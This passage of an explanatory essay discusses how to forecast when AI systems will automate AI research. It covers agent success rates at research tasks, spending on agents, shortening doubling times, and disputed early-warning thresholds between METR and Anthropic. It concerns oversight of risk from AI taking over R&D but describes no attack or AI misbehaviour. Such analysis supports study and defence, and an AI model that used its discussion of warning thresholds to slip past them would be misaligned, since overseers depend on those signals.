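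A better precursor would be the share of research tasks that AI completes alone, particularly the tasks that now delay the rest. OpenAI's agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. Raising the success rate for monitoring from 79% to 95% would make little difference if people still had to do most of the other work. METR's tests of judgement matter for the same reason. If METR's staff started to find AI-designed evaluations useful, this would be a sign that AI was taking over one of the remaining human jobs.

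Spending on agents is a weaker sign. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September, but researchers may spend more because agents have become useful or because they have been told to try them. The most direct test would be to measure how long each doubling takes while staff and computing power grow at their usual rate. Three doublings in a row, each shorter than the last, would be good evidence of a ratio below 1. But if they took 12, 9 and 6.8 months, the third would end 28 months after the start, and the same curve would reach its limit only 20 months later.

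None of these precursors has a known lead time or rate of false alarms, because the industry is going through this only once. Companies have set warning thresholds anyway. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A threshold is not yet a reliable warning if two groups with access to the same internal data can interpret it differently after the event.

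People outside AI companies have less evidence to forecast from. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. A forecaster inside the company may therefore foresee a break that the public cannot, just as the engineers who built the Paris Gun knew how high its shells would fly.
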